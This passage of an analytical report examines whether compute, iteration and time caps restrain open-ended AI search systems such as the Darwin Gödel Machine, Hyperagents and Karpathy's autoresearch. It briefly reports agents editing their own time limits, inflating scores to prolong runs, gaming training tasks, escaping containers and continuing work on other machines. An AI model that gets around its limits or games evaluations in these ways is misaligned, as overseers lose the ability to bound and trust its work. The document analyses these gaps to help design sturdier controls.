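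Any such reassurance also applies only to the searcher that produced the record. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer finds a flaw the tester missed. A developer who resumes a clean run with a better language model would have to start a new record.

### Stopping because of cost

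The estimates are more useful for deciding whether further searching is worth the money. Let U be the estimated chance that the next artifact is of a new kind, v the value of a new kind to the developer, and c the cost of a test. Another test is worthwhile if

v × U > c.

In the first toy search, 100,000 tests cost $83, or about 0.083 cents each. If a new kind is worth $1 and U, the chance that the next test finds one, is 2%, that test brings in 2 cents on average, so the search should continue. If each test cost 5 cents, the developer should stop immediately. Böhme's extrapolation formula predicts about 13 new kinds in the next 1,000 tests, which would cost 83 cents. Once U falls below about 1 in 1,200, the expected gain no longer covers the cost.

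Testers use simpler versions of this rule. Liyanage and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. Slides from the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy suggest stopping when the estimated chance of finding anything new falls to a threshold such as one in a million. That threshold suits fuzzers, which can test a million inputs in a few minutes. In a search that has produced only 100,000 artifacts, even a single kind seen once would give an estimate of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the threshold.

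The cost rule still depends on an estimate that may be wrong and on a value assigned to discoveries nobody has seen yet. A new kind that serves as a stepping stone may be worth far more than $1. But the developer can tolerate such errors because they usually do little harm. Stopping too late wastes some computing, and a developer who stops too early can resume the run from its archive.

Mistakes about safety may be irreversible, and the cost rule allows many of them. Suppose the toy search stops when U is 1 in 1,200. If somebody later runs it for another 100,000 tests and the chance of novelty stays the same, it will produce about 83 new kinds of artifact. The developer had a good reason to stop paying to find them but no evidence that they would all be harmless.

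## Does a cap hold back dangerous results?

A cap saves money whatever the search would have found next, but it holds back a dangerous result only if finding that result takes more computing than the cap allows. The cap must also count the kind of computing the search uses, and the search must not be able to raise the cap.

### How much computing does a dangerous result need?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has found that models get further through simulated multi-step cyberattacks when they have a larger budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. As in the five-step example, an agent that runs out of tokens after the third step never attempts the fifth, so a cap can stop an agent from finishing an attack even if it can still complete the first steps.

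In drug design, a small compute budget has been enough for a dangerous search. Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, redirected a drug-design model towards toxicity, and it produced about 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours. The candidates were only predictions, so someone would still have had to make and test them. But a compute cap could hardly have prevented the run. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ in six hours, or two millionths of the 10²⁵ operations at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A cap low enough to exclude such a run would also exclude many useful searches.

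The six hours also don't include the computing that had already gone into the model, and as with fine-tuning, most of the work was done before the run began.

Both results come from searches with an objective, which was an attack to complete in one and a toxicity score in the other. An open-ended search would have to find such results by chance. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 from an undirected search is dangerous. A run of 40,000 proposals would then contain four on average, but nothing in the program would pick them out. The developer might never notice them, but someone who later obtained the archive could search it with an objective of their own.

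The results a search gets from a given amount of computing also depend on how the search works. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the full system and its two reduced versions all began with the same agent, which solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks, but their results and costs differed widely.

| Version | Best agent's score on SWE-bench | Estimated cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | $22,000 |
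| The original agent makes every change | 39% | $10,000 |
| No archive, so each change builds on the latest working agent | 23% | $10,000 |

Someone who had watched only the version without an archive would have expected almost no progress and might have considered a full run harmless. The comparison is less clear per dollar, because the full system cost more than twice as much. If its costs were spread evenly over its 80 iterations, a $10,000 cap would have stopped it after about 36 of them, while letting the weaker versions finish.

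In the same run, a new agent at iteration 56 scored worse than its parent, but the search later built on it and produced an agent that beat all its predecessors. A cap of 56 iterations would have stopped the search before it produced the better agent.

Three runs on Polyglot, a smaller and cheaper set of coding tasks, averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. This suggests that after a few runs, a developer can predict the final score for a given budget fairly well. However, very different changes to the code can produce the same score, and a safety reviewer would care about the changes.

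### The same budget with a different start

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine, shows how much the starting point matters. It describes agents, called hyperagents, that have two parts. The task agent does the work that the experimenters score, such as reviewing a paper, and the meta agent rewrites the program. Both parts belong to the same program, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself.

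The researchers first ran the system for 100 iterations on two jobs, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. They then gave the resulting hyperagents a budget of 50 iterations on a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. During these iterations, the meta agent could change the task agent but not itself. The score is the share of grades that match those of human experts, and the gains are medians of five runs.

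| Task agent at the start | Meta agent | Gain after 50 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| From the earlier runs | Original | 0.10 |
| Original | From the earlier runs | 0.62 |
| From the earlier runs | From the earlier runs | 0.63 |

A meta agent that had practised on other jobs made progress on this one within 50 iterations. It carried over, among other things, a memory for lessons from earlier attempts and a program for tracking scores. A developer who had tested only the original hyperagent could have concluded that 50 iterations were too few to achieve anything on this job.

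The original agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format. In the second row, plausible values range from 0 to 0.56, so a practised task agent may sometimes help a good deal.

The advantage also shrank with a larger budget. In runs of 200 iterations, where the meta agent could rewrite itself again, the system reached 0.61 from the original hyperagent and 0.64 from the practised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So a tight cap can limit a search that starts from nothing but have little effect on one that inherits a good meta agent.

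### Is live open-ended search still too expensive?

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues considered open-ended search with physical robots too expensive to be practical. A researcher would need a robot and, for a search like POET, somebody to build each obstacle course by hand. Many open-ended systems have several interacting agents and would need several robots. Searches would therefore have to run in simulation.

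The price of a run hasn't fallen since then. At the five cents per core-hour assumed earlier, a 2019 POET run would cost about $3,000 and a 2020 run about $10,800, both less than the $22,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the kind of artifact has changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces software and tests it on tasks from real open-source projects. Its products don't need to be adapted from a simulated world to the real one, because an agent that can repair a program in an isolated test environment can repair the same program outside it.

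The earlier judgement may still hold for robots. Zhang and colleagues trained their four-legged robot only in simulation. But when the search produces code, the expense of acting in the world no longer does much to reinforce a cap, and running the search gets cheaper every year.

### What does the cap count?

A limit on training compute would not constrain the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it rewrites its agents' code while the underlying language models stay frozen. In each iteration, a language model reads the records of a task that the parent agent failed and proposes one general improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code.

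The rule for choosing parents shows why the number of iterations matters. Write α for an agent's score and n for the number of its working offspring. The agent's weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working offspring has a weight of 0.05. One that solves only 20% and has no offspring has a weight of 0.047, so the program is almost as likely to pick it. Each further iteration therefore gives the program another chance to build on an agent that looked unpromising.

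The full run took about two weeks, and most of the money probably went on testing. Of the 80 new agents, 41 (about 51%) could still edit code, so they went on from the first ten tasks to another 50. All 60 tasks cost around $350 per agent, or $14,350 for the 41 agents. That was roughly two-thirds of the total, before the longer tests for the best agents. In the reduced versions, only 32.5% of new agents could still edit code, so fewer went on to the expensive tests, which is part of why the full system cost more.

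On Polyglot, with a cheaper language model, the same number of tests cost $5. Testing 80 agents on 60 tasks each would cost $28,000 on SWE-bench and $400 on Polyglot, not counting the cost of writing the changes. A $1,000 limit would end the SWE-bench search within a few iterations but allow the Polyglot search to test all its agents. The best agent from Polyglot later scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original agent. The cheaper search therefore improved performance on the more expensive tasks, but by much less than the SWE-bench search, which reached 50%.

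A cap on training also doesn't limit what an agent can gain if somebody changes its language model afterwards. The researchers took the best agent from the SWE-bench run, which had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and switched it to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without any further search, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, while the original agent with the same new model solved 19%. On Polyglot, the same kind of switch added only about one percentage point over the original agent, so an old archive doesn't always gain much from a new model.

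### How European law counts computing

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). A company may go past this threshold, so it isn't a cap, but the company then has to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

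Because the threshold applies to cumulative compute, a company can't stay below it by dividing the training into stages. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Someone who modifies another company's model usually takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

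Search that uses a finished model seems to fall outside this count, however large the search is, because it doesn't train the model. This is an inference from the rules on training, which the legislators didn't write with open-ended search in mind. For example, a thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform 10²⁵ operations in 116 days. If they spent that time running a frozen model and testing the programs it wrote, none of those operations would be training.

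If a developer trains a later model on the artifacts from a search, those artifacts are synthetic training data, and the compute used to generate them should count towards the new model. But the developer may decide to do this months after the search ends. Until then, nobody can tell from the run itself whether its compute will count.

This gap may be reasonable given the law's purpose, which is to identify models that need closer scrutiny. The language model inside a search may already be above the threshold, in which case its provider has the corresponding duties. But the threshold is not a reliable limit on discovery, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made all its progress without adding to the training total.

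### A five-minute limit in an endless loop

A time limit can have a similar gap, even when it counts the right kind of computing. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a short program that lets an AI agent run experiments on training a small language model. The agent edits the training code, trains the model and scores how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. It keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise restores the earlier version. This is directed search, because the agent uses one score to choose what to keep, but no particular score ends the search.

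Each experiment gets five minutes, but accounts conflict on what ends the whole loop. Fortune (2026) cites an analyst who says Karpathy's instructions include a criterion for when the agent should stop looping and report its results. A guide from the software vendor Verdent quotes the instruction file, which tells the agent to "NEVER STOP" and to continue "until you are manually stopped". The file also forbids the agent to ask whether it is a good time to stop, since the person might be asleep. The notes in *karpathy/autoresearch* describe the same instruction, and VentureBeat quotes Karpathy as wanting agents to make research progress "indefinitely".

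The quoted instructions are better evidence than Fortune's summary. The criterion Fortune describes may be the five-minute limit, which tells the agent when to stop an individual experiment. The loop itself continues until a person interrupts it or something else fails or runs out.

At about 12 experiments an hour, one chip can run roughly 100 in a night and 2,016 in a week. Halving the limit to two and a half minutes wouldn't reduce the total computing, because the agent would run about twice as many experiments. Total computing is the limit per experiment multiplied by the number of experiments, and autoresearch fixes only the limit per experiment.

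The short limit affects which discoveries the agent makes, because it favours designs that learn quickly on the chip at hand. The agent discards a design that is behind after five minutes, even if it would have won after five hours. On a faster chip, the same five minutes allow more training, so a different design might win. The limit works well for its intended purpose, which is to make experiments comparable whatever the agent changes, but it doesn't bound the search.

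Having no overall limit can also be wasteful. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that turns a research hypothesis into a draft paper. Early versions often continued long after the main results were ready, which wasted money and sometimes made the paper worse, because the agents over-edited it or drifted from its subject. The researchers added limits on repetition and points at which a person can redirect the work.

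The system may also stop when it judges that another round would add little, and ask a person what to do. Abdelmoneum and colleagues don't consider the problem solved, because a run can keep producing text without producing ideas, and people can't tell the difference by counting tokens. Asking the system whether to continue is a sensible way to save money, but it has an obvious weakness as a safety measure because it leaves the decision to the same system that someone may need to stop.

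### Who can change the cap?

Autoresearch restricts its agent mostly through written instructions. They allow the agent to edit one file, `train.py`, and forbid it to edit `prepare.py`, which handles the data and the evaluation. The five-minute limit appears in both the instructions and the code. If the agent can edit the code that enforces the limit, the limit holds only as long as the agent follows its instructions.

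The Darwin Gödel Machine uses both a request and an enforced limit to deal with endless loops. The prompt for improvements includes a warning against writing them, because an agent could get stuck in one. The researchers also imposed a strict time limit on each execution inside the isolated environment, which stops an agent even if it ignores the warning.

Agents can rewrite their own tools and methods, but a fixed outer program maintains the archive, chooses the parents and counts the 80 iterations. Even an agent that became extremely good at editing its own code could not change that count through the edits it is allowed to make.

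Keeping a limit separate from the code a search can edit matters in practice. In 2024, an automated-research system edited its own time limit. A search that tries many changes can remove an editable limit by trial and error, which requires no understanding of the limit's purpose. Removing it may raise the score simply because longer experiments give better results.

Hyperagents move the boundary. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that proposes improvements follows a fixed prompt written by people. A hyperagent can rewrite that step along with everything else in its program, including its memory, its error handling and the number of times it calls a language model. Zhang and colleagues left these parts fixed:

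- the evaluator and the task data
- the language model
- the number of iterations
- the method of choosing parents, except in a preliminary experiment
- a time limit on each iteration

They give safety as one reason, as well as preventing agents from gaming the evaluation and keeping the runs comparable. The program shows the meta agent how many iterations remain, and the agent can plan around this budget but can't extend it.

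The amount of computing in an iteration can still grow. The first hyperagent calls the language model once for each task, so an evaluation on 100 tasks takes 100 calls. If a descendant made three attempts at every task and used a fourth call to choose the best, the same evaluation would take 400 calls and still count as part of one iteration. This is plausible because the Darwin Gödel Machine invented a method of this kind, and its better agents cost more to run. The hyperagent can't change the iteration limit, but it partly controls how much computing each iteration uses. Only the time limit and the separate limits on memory and computing restrict that amount.

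| Limit | Where it lies | Can the search get around it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Gödel Machine*: warning against endless loops | A prompt | Yes, by ignoring it |
| *Darwin Gödel Machine*: time per execution | The isolated environment | Not by editing its own code |
| *Darwin Gödel Machine*: 80 iterations | The outer program | Not by editing its own code |
| Hyperagents: number of iterations | The outer program | Not by editing its own code |
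| Hyperagents: model calls per task | The hyperagent's own code | Yes, up to the time and computing limits |
| Autoresearch: five minutes per experiment | The instructions and the code | Yes, if it can edit the code that enforces the limit |

Both systems made progress without access to their outer limits. With the iteration limit fixed at 80, hyperagents improved from 14% to 34% on a set of Polyglot tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 14% to 38%. Developers may therefore lose little by denying a system access to its limit, at least at this scale.

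### Limits that depend on what the search reports

Agents can sometimes influence a stopping rule even when it lies outside the code they can edit. For example, if the outer program ends a run once the best score has stopped rising, agents that inflate their scores also prolong the run. Zhang and colleagues kept their final test tasks away from the agents, but they note that this doesn't prevent an agent from gaming the training tasks.

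Hyperagents can develop their own ways of measuring progress. One wrote a program that compares the average score of its last five generations with the average of the five before, much as a plateau detector would. It used such records to decide which changes to pursue. If the researchers had also let it decide when to end the run, the same program would have served as a stopping rule that the search could rewrite.

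*Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests that researchers explore a part of the system that the agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. To be useful, that part would need to monitor the system independently. If it relied on records the agents write, they could change its decisions by changing the records, even if no one had designed them to deceive. It would do better to measure things the agents can't avoid, such as model calls that pass through an outside service or the machine's running time.

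If a search depends on bought language model calls, a spending limit held by the company that supplies the model stops the search when the account is empty, wherever its code is running. The limit wouldn't stop a search that has its own copy of a model, and it doesn't count computing that the search does on other machines. Someone also has to set the prices correctly, which went wrong in the FrontierMath attempts.

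Zhang and colleagues also ran their agents in containers with a restricted workspace and no general internet access. An agent that can get out of its container, as OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026, may be able to reach a limit even if that limit is outside the code it can edit. An agent that can start jobs on another computer could continue the search there after the original run had ended on schedule.

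People can always raise the limit, and good results at iteration 80 may persuade them to allow 80 more. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems may change faster than people can audit them, in which case the person who approves an extension would be relying mainly on the scores. It would help if those who want the results could request more iterations but someone else decided whether to allow them.

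Researchers who want more capable searches see the fixed outer loop as a limitation to remove. Zhang and colleagues have tried letting hyperagents change how the program chooses parents, and they propose extending this to the evaluation, the environment the code runs in and eventually the hardware. They point out that every working system has some fixed boundary. A limit must lie outside that boundary to hold during such a run, so developers have to move the limit each time before they move the boundary outwards.
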